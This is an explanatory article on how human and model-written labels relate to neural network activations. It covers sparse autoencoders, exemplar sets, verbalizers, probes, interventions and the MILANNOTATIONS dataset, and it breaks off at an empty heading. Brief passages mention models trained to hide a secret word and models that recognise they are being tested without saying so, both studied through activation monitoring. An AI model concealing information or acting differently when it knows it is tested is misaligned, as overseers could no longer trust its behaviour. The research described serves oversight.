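# What human annotators can and cannot label when describing neural network activations

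## Activations and what annotators are shown in their place

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a long series of calculations. The intermediate numbers it computes are its activations. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside trained networks, want to describe these numbers in ordinary language. They need labels, which are short texts that state what a part of a network responds to or what information it holds for a given input. Some labels come from programs and some from people. Nobody can read activations, so human annotators work from the input, a collection of inputs, or the output.

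### A sentence as a table of numbers

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it holds one list of numbers, a vector, for each token. Take the sentence "They closed the old bridge", and suppose that each word is one token and that the model keeps only four numbers per token. After some middle layer, the vector at "bridge" might be

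(0.8, −1.2, 0.1, 2.4)

and the vector at "closed" might be (0.2, 0.9, −0.4, 0.3). Both are invented. An activation, then, is the set of numbers at one layer for one input, and researchers usually treat it as a vector of this kind. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) gives the general form: for an input x, the activations at one layer make up a table with as many rows as x has tokens and d columns, where d is the count of numbers per token. The invented model has five rows and four columns at each layer. In real models d typically runs to thousands, and there are dozens of layers, each with a table of its own.

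In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a transformer, the design behind most current language models, as a running sum. Each layer adds two outputs to the vector it receives. The first comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and the second comes from a small network called the MLP, which transforms the vector at its own position. The activation at "bridge" can therefore carry information about the closing, which an annotator who saw only the last word would miss.

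### Why the numbers mean nothing to a reader

The fourth number, 2.4, does not necessarily stand for something like "is a structure", because nobody assigned it a meaning. Training adjusts the network to improve its predictions, and any arrangement of numbers that achieves this will do.

Barez and colleagues explain that nothing in the computation singles out individual positions in the list of numbers that makes up the running sum between layers. A quarter turn of the first two axes of the invented space changes the vector at "bridge" from (0.8, −1.2, 0.1, 2.4) to (1.2, 0.8, 0.1, 2.4). If the weights that read and write the vector are rotated the same way, the model produces exactly the same text. The two lists hold the same information, so the −1.2 in second place cannot have a meaning of its own.

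Inside an MLP, a nonlinear function acts on each number separately, so individual positions, called neurons, can matter. However, one neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to people, a property known as polysemanticity. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that networks encode more concepts than they have dimensions, so concepts have to share neurons. This hypothesis is unconfirmed, and polysemantic neurons can also arise in other ways.

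A reader can learn a little more by comparing vectors. If the vectors at "bridge" and "viaduct" lie close together, the network probably treats the two words alike. The reader has to work out from the words in what respect it does so.

### Units and sparse autoencoder features

Much labelling work therefore starts from a unit, which is one direction in activation space that gets its own description. The simplest unit is a neuron, whose value is one number from the list. In image networks the usual unit is a convolutional channel, a filter that the network applies to every patch of a picture, with a separate value for each patch. For a direction that combines several positions in the list, the value is the sum of each activation multiplied by the direction's matching entry. The direction (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5) gives 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.05 + 1.2 = 2.25 at "bridge" and −0.4 at "closed".

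A sparse autoencoder is a common tool for finding useful directions. It is a second network, which researchers train to rebuild the activations of the first from a few active components at a time. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, set out its two layers. The encoder computes a value for each feature i from the activation h:

f_i = max(0, w_i · h + b_i)

where w_i is a list of learned weights and b_i a learned offset. With the direction above as the weights and an offset of −1, the feature has the value 1.25 at "bridge". At "closed" the sum is negative, so the value is 0. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation as a weighted sum,

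h ≈ b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + …

where d_i is the direction that belongs to feature i and b is a constant. Training reduces the error of the rebuilt activation together with a penalty on the size of the feature values, and the penalty pushes most features to zero on any given token. Templeton and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Anthropic on its Claude 3 Sonnet model, trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 of them had a nonzero value on a token.

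This procedure does not name the features. The researchers in that work called feature number 31,164,353 the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature only after examining the texts on which its value was high.

### Top-activating examples and the exemplar set

A unit has a value on every possible input, far too many for anyone to look through. The usual remedy is to rank the inputs in a dataset by the unit's value and to show people the highest. These are the unit's top-activating examples. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), which also introduced MILAN, a method for labelling units in image networks, and a dataset of human descriptions to train it, makes the idea precise. The exemplar set of unit i is

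E = {x : f_i(x) > η}

Here x is an input (for a convolutional channel, a patch of an image), f_i(x) is the unit's value on that input, and η is a threshold. The formula selects the inputs on which the unit's value is above η.

The threshold η sets how strongly a unit must respond to an image for annotators to see that image. Suppose a unit has the values 9, 7, 4, 1 and 0 on five images. Setting η = 5 keeps two images, and η = 0.5 keeps four. The unit hardly responds to the fourth, so including it may make it harder to spot what the images have in common. A high threshold keeps only the few most extreme cases, which may resemble each other more than the unit's ordinary cases do.

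*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* sets the threshold η at the 99th percentile of each unit's activations. The rule therefore works for units on different scales, where a value of 3 may be extreme for one unit and ordinary for another. Each set contains the 15 images that activate the unit most, with masks marking the regions where it responded.

An annotator who works from E never sees what the unit does below the threshold, so some labelling procedures add a few examples from lower in the ranking. E also depends on the dataset it is drawn from. A unit that responds to Arabic script will have poor examples in an English corpus. Some sparse autoencoder features, which researchers call "dead", stay at zero throughout a large sample of text and so have no top-activating examples to show.

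### Inputs, examples and outputs

Annotators can work from a single input, from a unit's top-activating examples, or from outputs.

When an activation comes from a single input, the annotator reads the text or looks at the picture that produced it. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) uses film reviews, among other texts. It pairs the activation from near the end of a review with a question about the review, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" For a favourable review, the label is "Yes". Anyone who has read the review can supply this label without knowing that a network is involved.

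Annotators have to read top-activating examples differently, by looking for what the marked parts of many inputs have in common. One unit in a scene-classification network responds to grass when animals are nearby but not to grass alone. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* labels it "patches of grass near animals". Displays for text look much the same. Templeton and colleagues show excerpts from the 20 texts on which a feature's value is highest, and colour each token by the strength of the response. The excerpts for feature 31,164,353 come from passages about a local park, a fort and a drive before sunset, and all mention the same bridge.

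One of the two forms of output is the text that the model writes. In an example from *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024), the model is told to imagine being a pirate and asked what colour the sky is, and it replies "It be blue, matey". One label for the activation on that prompt is "Like a pirate", which answers a question about how the assistant will speak.

In the other form, annotators see how the output changes when researchers turn a unit up, holding its value high while the model runs. When Anthropic turned up the Golden Gate Bridge feature and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the bridge. "Brings up the Golden Gate Bridge" would be a fair label for what this unit causes. Researchers need to choose the size of the increase carefully, since a small one may leave the text unchanged and a large one may ruin it.

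Annotators can be shown word lists instead of running text. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe two ways to obtain them. One is to turn a feature up and record the tokens whose scores change most. The other is to multiply the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to score its next token, which takes less computation because it doesn't require running the model. They pass the lists to a language model for description, but a person could read them just as well.

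Annotators can label the same unit differently depending on whether they see the inputs that activate it or the outputs it affects. One feature in that work has its highest values on sentences about competition in business and finance, but when the researchers turn it up, the model's output moves towards war. An annotator who saw only the inputs would write something like "competitive business", and one who saw only the outputs would write "war". An annotator would need to see both to arrive at trade wars and bidding wars.

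### Unit labels, instance labels and the training format

A unit label, such as "patches of grass near animals", describes what one unit responds to across many inputs. It can also describe what the unit causes, as "war" does. An instance label, such as "like a pirate", applies to the activation from one particular input.

Instance labels and feature labels cannot replace each other. A single activation may contain hundreds of active features, and an instance label does not identify which of them carried the information. A feature label is also incomplete. Even a correct label for the Golden Gate Bridge feature leaves out everything else in the activation at the word "bridge", such as whether the passage was a complaint about traffic or a travel guide.

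Instance labels matter most for training a verbalizer, a language model that takes activations as input and describes them or answers questions about them. Each training example consists of an activation, a question and an answer. The vectors below are made up, and the first row reuses the sentence about the old bridge.

| Where the activation comes from | Activation | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
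| "They closed the old bridge" | (0.8, −1.2, 0.1, 2.4) | Can people use the bridge? | No |
| A favourable film review | (−0.3, 1.7, 0.6, 0.2) | Is this a positive sentiment? | Yes |
| A question about the sky, after an instruction to be a pirate | (1.1, 0.4, −2.0, 0.9) | How will the assistant speak? | Like a pirate |

The verbalizer receives the activation vectors in the second column but not the text in the first. Karvonen and colleagues give it a prompt that contains the layer number, some placeholder tokens and the question. They rescale the vectors and add them to the verbalizer's own activations at the placeholders. Training then raises the probability of the correct answer given the question and the activation. A human annotator reads the text and has no use for the vectors. The annotator's answer and the vector are connected only in the dataset, where a program stores them together.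 If a program or another language model writes the answer instead, the label is synthetic.

### What the labels are for

With a catalogue of unit labels, researchers can search a network for the parts that concern them. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* describes two such searches. One is for units that respond to human faces in networks trained on pictures with blurred faces. The other is for units that respond to printed text in images, so that researchers can delete those units where the text misleads a classifier.

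Researchers want labels for single activations mainly because a model's activations may contain information that its text leaves out. Pan and colleagues want to monitor a model's tendencies before they appear in its output, and to steer them. Karvonen and colleagues apply their verbalizers to models that other researchers trained to hint at a secret word without stating it, and ask the verbalizers for the word. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a related use in safety testing before release, in which researchers check the activations for signs that the model has recognised that it is being tested when its written answers do not mention this.

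Hand labelling alone cannot cover every feature. At one minute per feature, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 280 years to label 34 million features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues exclude manual labelling from their task because they want a procedure that can handle millions of features. A verbalizer can also produce text for activations that nobody has examined, but one trained on questions and answers needs correct answers to learn from. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, regard this as the core limitation of supervised methods, which can train on an activation only if researchers have some way to find out what it encodes.

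## Why a label describes the material shown and not the internal state

Annotators see a text but not what the network computed from it, so they can label the text correctly without knowing whether the label also describes the activation the text produced.

### The argument in symbols

Let x be the input. The annotator reads x and writes a label L, so the label is a function of the input:

L = g(x)

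Here g stands for everything that happens between reading and writing, including the annotator's knowledge and instructions. The network starts from the same input and computes an activation h:

h = f(x)

*Conditional probing* (2021) treats the representation as a deterministic function of the input and the label as some property, such as a word's part of speech. The label does not depend on the network. If researchers replaced the network with an untrained one, the activations would change and every label would stay the same.

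A label can still be true of the activation h = f(x), but only if some rule d gives the correct label from h alone, so that d(f(x)) = g(x) for every input x in question. Such a rule exists only if any two inputs that produce the same activation also have the same label. Annotators cannot tell whether this condition holds by reading the material carefully, because it depends on f.

### Two prompts with one activation

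Suppose a dataset contains two prompts equally often, "They closed the old bridge for good" and "They closed the old bridge for the night". Annotators label whether the bridge will open again, correctly answering "No" for the first prompt and "Yes" for the second. Researchers record the activation at "bridge", which is (0.8, −1.2, 0.1, 2.4) in both cases.

A decoder that receives this vector cannot tell which prompt it came from. If it answers "Yes" with probability p, it is right with probability p on one prompt and 1 − p on the other. Its average accuracy is

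½p + ½(1 − p) = ½

whatever p is. A larger decoder would do no better, and more careful annotators would not help, since they made no mistake.

Training on these labels teaches the verbalizer to guess. The usual training loss is the average of −log(probability given to the correct answer). If p is the probability given to "Yes", the loss here is −½ log p − ½ log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = ½. The verbalizer therefore learns to answer "Yes" half the time and "No" half the time, and it words these guesses like any other answer. If three quarters of the prompts ended in "for the night", the best p would be 0.75, and a verbalizer that always output "Yes" would be right 75% of the time. That accuracy could be mistaken for partial success at reading activations, when it would reflect only how often bridges reopen in the dataset.

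*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) points out that a transformer's activation at a token depends only on that token and the text before it. Two prompts that begin with the same words therefore have identical activations throughout the shared opening. An annotator who reads a whole prompt can label an activation with something that appears only later in the text. Researchers can prevent this by showing annotators only the text up to and including the token in question.

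Nikolaou and colleagues prove that, for almost all parameter settings, different prompts give different last-token activations, and they found no collisions in billions of comparisons across six models. The condition above therefore holds for every possible label, from the prompt's sentiment to its number of vowels, which makes it too weak to be useful. A rule that recovers the label from the activation exists, but it may have to reconstruct the whole prompt first. Their algorithm for this needs the activations at every position, and they leave an efficient method for a single activation to future work. A verbalizer of limited capacity may also be unable to tell two nearby vectors apart, in which case it has the same problem as in the toy case.

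Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, suspect that this happens in practice. They judged that the answers in LatentQA, the question-and-answer dataset of Pan and colleagues, are often hard to retrieve from the activations, so training on them may reward guessing. To build a replacement, they had a language model split another model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. Swapping only the dataset raised the verbalizer's chance-adjusted score on their tests from 0.244 to 0.310. This fits their diagnosis, although the new questions also differ in subject and come from a newer model. The language model also judges whether a question is "plausibly answerable" from text alone, without access to the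 activations.

When a verbalizer gives a wrong answer, the activation may lack the information or the verbalizer may have failed to retrieve it, and the answer alone doesn't show which. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) give the example of a verbalizer that gets the date or host wrong for a sentence about an awards ceremony. They separate the two steps by having one model reconstruct the text from the activation and another answer from the reconstruction. On activations from Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the overall score from 0.49, for the best earlier method, to 0.61 with the same model as decoder. Some of the earlier errors therefore probably arose in decoding. The gain may be partly an artefact, though, because the language model that scored the answers had also supplied the training reward.

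### Information that no annotator asks about

An activation can also hold more than any label mentions. The function f includes the network's weights, which store a great deal from training that is not in x. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes information about the input that the model removes during processing from knowledge that the model adds. For example, if a prompt is just the name of someone the annotator doesn't know, a model that has read the person's biography may add their home country to the activation. The annotator, who sees only the name, has no reason to ask about the country and could not name it.

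Labels drawn from a text do not train a verbalizer to report information that the model adds to it. Karvonen and colleagues train on questions about the text but test for information absent from it, such as biographical facts that a model had learned earlier, so a verbalizer has to generalise beyond its labels to succeed.

A verbalizer, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words, can score well on questions about the text without describing the internal state. Li and colleagues asked a verbalizer trained on LatentQA for facts such as the currency of a country named in the prompt. They put the same questions to an ordinary copy of the model that saw the text but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, both averaged 64%. With Ministral 8B, the text-only model scored higher, 68% to 61%. In another test, they reconstructed the prompts from activations and gave the reconstructions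 to a text-only model, which answered 82% of the currency questions correctly, compared with the verbalizer's 79%. A verbalizer could therefore reach its score by recovering the text and answering from general knowledge, a shortcut that researchers call text inversion.

To test whether the verbalizer's answers came from the activations or from its own training, Li and colleagues trained models on biographies of invented people. When both the names and the attributes were made up, the verbalizer scored zero on all six attributes, although the model under study had learned them. When the names were realistic and the attributes were shuffled, the verbalizer's answers matched the original, stereotyped attributes better than the shuffled ones that the model had learned. In a reversed set-up, only the verbalizer was trained on the invented facts, and it still named the right attribute in 12% to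 45% of cases, depending on the attribute. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. The activations cannot have supplied the facts, because they came from a model that was never trained on those facts.

### Unit labels and output labels

When labeling a unit, the annotator sees the exemplar set E instead of one input, so the label is L = g(E). Two units with the same exemplar set get the same label even if they behave differently on every other input. The values below are invented.

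| Text | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Fog over the Golden Gate Bridge | 9 | 9 |
| Cycling across the Golden Gate Bridge | 8 | 8 |
| The Brooklyn Bridge at dawn | 0 | 4 |
| A suspension bridge in Lisbon | 0 | 4 |
| A recipe for onion soup | 0 | 0 |

With the threshold η at 5, annotators see the same two texts for both units and write "Golden Gate Bridge" both times. The label fits unit A but is too narrow for unit B. Lowering the threshold to 3 would expose the difference, but many functions can agree on any finite set of examples and still differ on other inputs. Researchers therefore test labels on inputs the annotators did not see.

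Output labels are more closely connected to the activation, because the model computes its output from it, but different states can lead to the same output. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives an example in which a hidden quantity Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the internal state R equals Z. The model gives its two candidate answers the scores (0, −2) when Z is 0 and (0, −1) when Z is 1. The first answer scores higher in both cases, so an annotator who sees only the winning answer writes the same label for both states.

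The general rule is that later steps of a computation can lose information about Z and cannot add any. With S for the scores, Ẑ for the final answer and H for the remaining uncertainty about Z,

H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ)

An annotator can recover some of the lost information about the internal state by seeing many outputs. In the example, if the model samples answers in proportion to the exponentials of their scores, it picks the second answer about 12% of the time when the internal variable Z is 0 and 27% when Z is 1. An annotator would notice this difference with a few hundred samples from each state, but not with a single reply. Similarly, "like a pirate" may be the right label for a reply whether the model is following an instruction to be a pirate or copying the style of earlier messages.

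### Present, decodable, used

An annotator who reads a film review and labels it "favourable" establishes that the sentiment is present in the input. The label does not establish that the sentiment is decodable, meaning that some rule recovers it from the activation, or that the model uses it, meaning that it affects what the model does next. People who treat a human label as a description of an activation often assume that the model uses the labelled information without testing either claim.

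A probe tests decodability. It is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations, with the annotators' labels as the correct answers. In its linear form it computes a score

s = w · h + b

and predicts one label if s is positive and the other if it is negative. The direction (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and the offset −1 from the earlier sparse autoencoder example could also serve as w and b. The score is then positive at "bridge" and negative at "closed", so this probe could separate a word for a structure from a word for an action. If a probe predicts the labels of new inputs well, the activation separates differently labelled inputs clearly enough for a simple rule to work. The annotator could not have checked this by reading.

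The probe should be simple because a powerful one can compute the label itself. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) compares this to "decoding from the retina" in neuroscience. A good enough decoder could identify objects from retinal signals, but this would not show that the retina recognises objects. Researchers therefore compare a probe with a control that uses random labels. Barez and colleagues describe the measure as selectivity, which is accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the random ones. If a probe scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones, it may owe most of its success to its own capacity. The same 95% would be better evidence about the activation if the probe scored only 55% on the random labels.

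Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because the property may be absent or the probe may be too weak to find it. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, notes that researchers often take low accuracy to mean that the property is absent.

An intervention tests use. Researchers change the activation and watch the output. One procedure removes the component along the probe's direction:

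h′ = h − ((h · w) / ‖w‖²) w

For the vector at "bridge", h · w is 2.25 and ‖w‖² is 1, which gives h′ = (−0.325, −0.075, −1.025, 1.275). Now h′ · w is zero, so the probe no longer separates the words. If the model then does worse at a task that needs the property, it was probably using the information. If nothing changes, the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. In activation patching, researchers copy the relevant component from a run on one input into a run on another. If they copy it from a favourable review to an unfavourable one and the model's verdict becomes more favourable, the component carried information that the model uses.

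Probes and interventions can give conflicting results. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision models that count objects. In the final layer, probes recover the count accurately from the tokens that cover the objects, but patching those tokens doesn't affect the answer. In the middle layers, patching the object tokens changes the answer, although probes recover little about the count. The middle-layer result complicates the view in *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) that probing gives an upper bound on the information a model could use. The bound holds for an ideal probe, but an actual probe may recover much less information.

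*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports similar mismatches between decoding and intervention in models trained on images and text. In Chameleon-7B, a one-dimensional probe separates spatial from symbolic problems across a wide band of early layers, but intervention has its largest effect at layer 5. In part of another model, BAGEL, the distinction can be decoded at particular layers, but intervening along a single direction has no effect.

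### Objections to the argument

Scientists can infer a hidden state from an observation only when the observation depends on that state. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) includes thermometers among its examples of things that carry information, and a thermometer does so because its reading changes with the temperature. A label written from the input does not depend on the activation in this way. It is more like an estimate of today's temperature from the calendar, which can be accurate only because people have already used thermometers to establish how temperature varies with the date. In interpretability, the corresponding measurements have to come from probes and interventions.

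Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, observe that researchers can learn what people believe by offering them bets. A language model cannot collect winnings and may not care about money. However, researchers can read every number inside the model, alter any of them and restart it with no memory of earlier trials. This access gives them less reason to rely on an annotator's inference alone.

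A stronger objection is that annotators could work from better material. They could label the one difference between two prompts, while researchers compare the resulting activations. If the activations are identical, the label cannot describe a difference between them. If they differ, the labelled difference is a reasonable candidate for the cause, though changing a word usually changes several properties at once. Annotators can also label outputs that researchers produced by altering an activation, so those labels depend on the activation.

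Intervening on the internal state narrows the gap between the label and that state, because the material shown then depends on it. Some of the uncertainty is then about what the intervention changed. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) argues that when researchers edit a representation, it is difficult or even impossible to establish that they changed only the property they meant to change. It proposes changing the input instead, for instance by altering the grammatical number of a noun in a real sentence, and measuring the effect on the noun's representation.

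Language models have the same limit as human annotators. Barez and colleagues describe LatentQA as using a language model to write the prompts, questions and answers. Zhao and colleagues use one model to write questions about short texts and another to score the answers against those texts. Like people, these models compute the label g(x) from the text x. A more capable labeller may describe the text better, but that does not show whether the internal state h separates the labels.

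Unlike a human annotator, a model that receives the activation h can give an answer that depends on it. It may also describe its own activations better than another model would. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) attributes this advantage to architecture, because a model already works in its own representational space, while another model needs a translation. But if the answers it was trained on came from texts, it can still learn the shortcuts that Li and colleagues found.

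### What survives, and the case of beliefs

A human label is good evidence about the input but a hypothesis about the activation. For some purposes, a successful probe is enough to support that hypothesis. For example, a monitor that flags dangerous requests has to detect them reliably, which it can do even if the model never uses the information the monitor reads. A claim about what the model does with a request also needs evidence from an intervention.

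Claims about a model's beliefs need still more evidence. Suppose annotators mark "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as false, but a model represents it as true. The label is factually correct but doesn't describe the model's internal state. A probe trained on such labels would be scored as wrong when it read that state correctly. *Language Models as Models of Language* describes a test for this, in which researchers shift the activation to move the probe's prediction towards the correct label. If the model's performance improves, its earlier state probably misrepresented the facts.

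Philosophers disagree about what is required for activations to count as representations. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's criteria, which require a system to use the information that its activations carry and to be able to misrepresent. It rejects the second requirement, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain success or failure. *Are language models rational?* (2024) adds that a state can represent the world without being a belief, because beliefs have their own standard of correctness, by which an untrue belief is defective.

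Herrmann and Levinstein propose accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as criteria for a belief-like representation. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree. Annotators can help test the first three. They can mark statements as true or false to test accuracy, pair statements with their negations to test coherence, and label statements on many subjects to test whether the same representation works across them. They cannot establish use by labelling statements, because use depends on whether the model draws on the representation to produce its output.

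The same difficulty arises when researchers want to know whether a model believes it is being tested. An annotator can mark a conversation as artificial, but that is the annotator's opinion of the conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues regard the model's underlying belief as unobservable. They rewrote test conversations to make them more realistic and found that signs of suspicion became rarer in their natural language autoencoder's output.

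## What people write when asked to describe a unit

Researchers can get a label for a unit by showing a person the examples that activate it most and asking for a description in the person's own words. In 2022, *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* collected such descriptions for 20,272 units from seven image networks in a dataset called MILANNOTATIONS, and used it to train a labelling program, MILAN.

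### The MILANNOTATIONS task

Six of the seven networks are paired versions of AlexNet and ResNet152, which classify images, and BigGAN, which generates them. In each pair, one version was trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted by the object they show, and the other on Places365, a collection of scenes. The seventh network, DINO, was trained on ImageNet pictures without their class labels.

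The annotators were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For each unit, they saw the 15 images in its exemplar set, with the active regions highlighted. The researchers asked them to summarise everything inside those regions in one sentence, without mentioning the highlighting, and told them that the regions might all show the same thing or several different things. Three people described each unit.

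Workers needed at least 100 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 95% to take part. They also had to pass a short test by choosing the best description for two units from VGG-16, a network outside the dataset. Passing shows that a worker can recognise a good description, but writing one is probably harder.

Workers spent about 30 seconds on each description and earned $0.08 for it, or about $9.60 an hour. The dataset has three descriptions per unit, so each unit cost $0.24 in pay. Its roughly 60,000 descriptions took about 500 hours and cost about $4,800 in pay, excluding the marketplace's fees and the researchers' time.

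The average description is 4.5 words long. For AlexNet trained on ImageNet, adjectives fall from 24% of the words in descriptions of the first layer to 10% in the fifth, while nouns rise from 38% to 46%. BigGAN works in the opposite direction, from an abstract code to a picture, and adjectives rise from 8% in its first layer to 23% in its last. Workers saw only images, so the difference must come from what the images had in common. Units near the pixels respond more to colours and textures, and units further away respond more to objects. The trend is weaker in ResNet152, where adjectives fall only from 12% to 9% on ImageNet.

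### What the agreement scores measure

The researchers measured how well the descriptions of a unit agreed with BERTScore, which compares two texts word by word. A language model turns each word into a vector that depends on the words around it. For two texts with word vectors a_i and b_j,

P = average over i of max_j cos(a_i, b_j)

R = average over j of max_i cos(a_i, b_j)

BERTScore = 2PR / (P + R)

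where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. The formula pairs each word with its closest counterpart in the other text, so "beak" gets some credit for matching "bill". Unrelated English sentences often score above 0.8, so many researchers rescale the result to (F − c)/(1 − c), where F is the raw score and c the average for random pairs of sentences. With c = 0.85, a raw score of 0.88 becomes 0.2. The values in MILANNOTATIONS are so low that they are probably rescaled.

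| Network | Training images | Units | BERTScore between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 1,152 | 0.25 |
| AlexNet | Places365 | 1,376 | 0.27 |
| ResNet152 | ImageNet | 3,904 | 0.21 |
| ResNet152 | Places365 | 3,904 | 0.17 |
| BigGAN | ImageNet | 3,744 | 0.26 |
| BigGAN | Places365 | 4,992 | 0.24 |
| DINO | ImageNet | 1,200 | 0.23 |

To interpret a score of 0.25, which is not the share of units people agreed on, one would need to know how similar descriptions of two different units are. That similarity could be well above zero, because descriptions of images share many phrases, such as "parts of" and "objects with". The researchers report no such baseline, so the scores do not show how much of the agreement is due to the unit.

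Comparisons between networks are safer, since the same measure applies to all of them. The researchers take the differences as a sign that some networks have clearer exemplar sets than others. Description length may also contribute, because longer descriptions are more likely to include words without a good match.

BERTScore may also miss differences that matter. The Lily Weng Lab's *Quantitative Evaluations* compares MILAN with a newer method, DnD, on units in a classifier's final layer, where the correct label is the name of the class. DnD's descriptions scored 0.18 higher than MILAN's on a measure of whole-sentence similarity to the correct labels, but only 0.008 higher on BERTScore. The two scales differ, so these gaps are not directly comparable.

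### Wording, level of detail and content

Two people can describe the same unit differently because they chose different words, gave more or less detail, or saw different things in the images. One way to tell these cases apart is to ask which new images would fit each description. If the same images fit both, only the wording differs. If one description fits every image the other fits and some others too, they differ in detail. Otherwise they differ in content. The examples below come from MILANNOTATIONS.

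| Three people's descriptions of one unit | Main difference |
|---|---|
| "objects that are in pairs"; "two of the same object next to each other"; "the edge of two round things next to each other" | Wording between the first two, detail in the last |
| "the legs of animals"; "legs of birds and animals"; "upper portion of animal legs" | Detail |
| "red objects"; "bright red and yellow objects"; "bright glowing areas that include yellow" | Content |
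| "whiskers of animals and flowers"; "items with many thin lines in a row"; "lines radiating out from a common nucleus" | Content |
| "chains, poles and animals"; "long, thin objects"; "brown snakes" | Detail or content |

The descriptions of animal legs would be roughly interchangeable in a catalogue of units, but the colour descriptions would not. A tomato fits "red objects", while a yellow street lamp fits "bright glowing areas that include yellow". Someone searching the network for units that respond to red would find this unit under the first of these descriptions but miss it under the second.

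In the last row, all three people may have described the 15 images correctly. One listed what was in them, another named a property the things shared, and the third named one kind of thing. The instruction to summarise everything in the regions permits both a list and a generalisation. The choice matters for new images, because "long, thin objects" predicts a response to a pencil and "brown snakes" does not.

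The researchers selected these triples as illustrations, so the triples do not show how common each kind of disagreement is. Measuring that would require sorting a random sample of pairs of labels. *Reader–Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026) uses a suitable scheme, in which a language model classifies two labels for the same unit as the same, compatible or different, or marks one of them as uninformative. "Compatible" includes pairs where one label is a narrower version of the other. Such a scheme could separate harmless paraphrases in MILANNOTATIONS from cases where people saw different things, which a single BERTScore mixes together.

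### Why MILAN scores higher than people do

MILAN learns from the human descriptions to estimate two probabilities. One is p(d | E), the probability that a person would describe the exemplar set E with the text d. The other is p(d), the probability of that text for any unit at all. It generates 50 candidate descriptions and picks the one with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − 0.2 log p(d)

MILAN scores a description by taking its log-probability for the unit and subtracting 0.2 times its log-probability in general, which favours specific descriptions. Suppose "objects" has log-probabilities of −2.0 for the unit and −2.0 in general, and "animal legs" has −2.8 and −9.0. "Objects" is more probable for the unit, but it scores −1.6 and "animal legs" scores −1.0, so MILAN chooses "animal legs".

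The researchers trained MILAN on 90% of the units in a network and compared its descriptions of the other 10% with the human ones. The BERTScores ranged from 0.28, for ResNet152 on Places365, to 0.52, for BigGAN on Places365. In every network they tested this way, MILAN scored higher than people's descriptions did when compared with each other, and for BigGAN on Places365 its score was more than twice as high. These scores don't necessarily mean that MILAN describes units better than people do.

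That conclusion follows only if the researchers computed both scores the same way, and they do not explain how they combined the three human descriptions for either score. Suppose a description scores 0.10, 0.20 and 0.45 against three people's texts. The average is 0.25, but some implementations of BERTScore keep only the best match, 0.45. If the researchers used the best match for MILAN and the average of all pairs for people, the gap could arise without any difference in quality.

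Even with identical formulas, MILAN would have an advantage. If each description is a point in space, person k's description can be written as c + e_k, where c is the centre of what people write about the unit and e_k is that person's deviation from it. If the deviations are independent and average out to zero, with a mean squared length of s², the expected squared distance is 2s² between two people's descriptions but only s² between c and any one person's description. A program that always produced the typical description would therefore be closer to people's descriptions than those are to each other, even if it captured nothing about the unit that people missed.

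MILAN's descriptions do look more typical than people's. In the researchers' tests on held-out units, they average 2.7 words and use about 1,000 different words in total, while the human descriptions average 4.5 words and use about 4,600. NetDissect, an older program that gives each unit a single label from a fixed list, is another reason for caution. Its labels score 0.25 and 0.22 against the human descriptions of the two ResNet152 networks, higher than the 0.21 and 0.17 that people score against each other, even though a one-word label from a list is unlikely to be a better description than a person's sentence.

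Comparisons between programs do not have this problem, because the researchers scored every program against the same human texts. On networks left out of its training, MILAN scored 0.31 to 0.38, the same program without the second term 0.27 to 0.34, and NetDissect 0.21 to 0.25. The researchers call these tests a sanity check and do not offer them as direct evidence that MILAN is reliable. MILAN made some obvious errors, such as writing "similar color patterns" where a person wrote "sea life" and describing a crowd as "athletes".

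To compare MILAN with people fairly, the researchers could set aside one person's description of each unit, then score both it and MILAN's description against the other two. The dataset already has three descriptions per unit, which is enough.

### Agreement on what deserves a name

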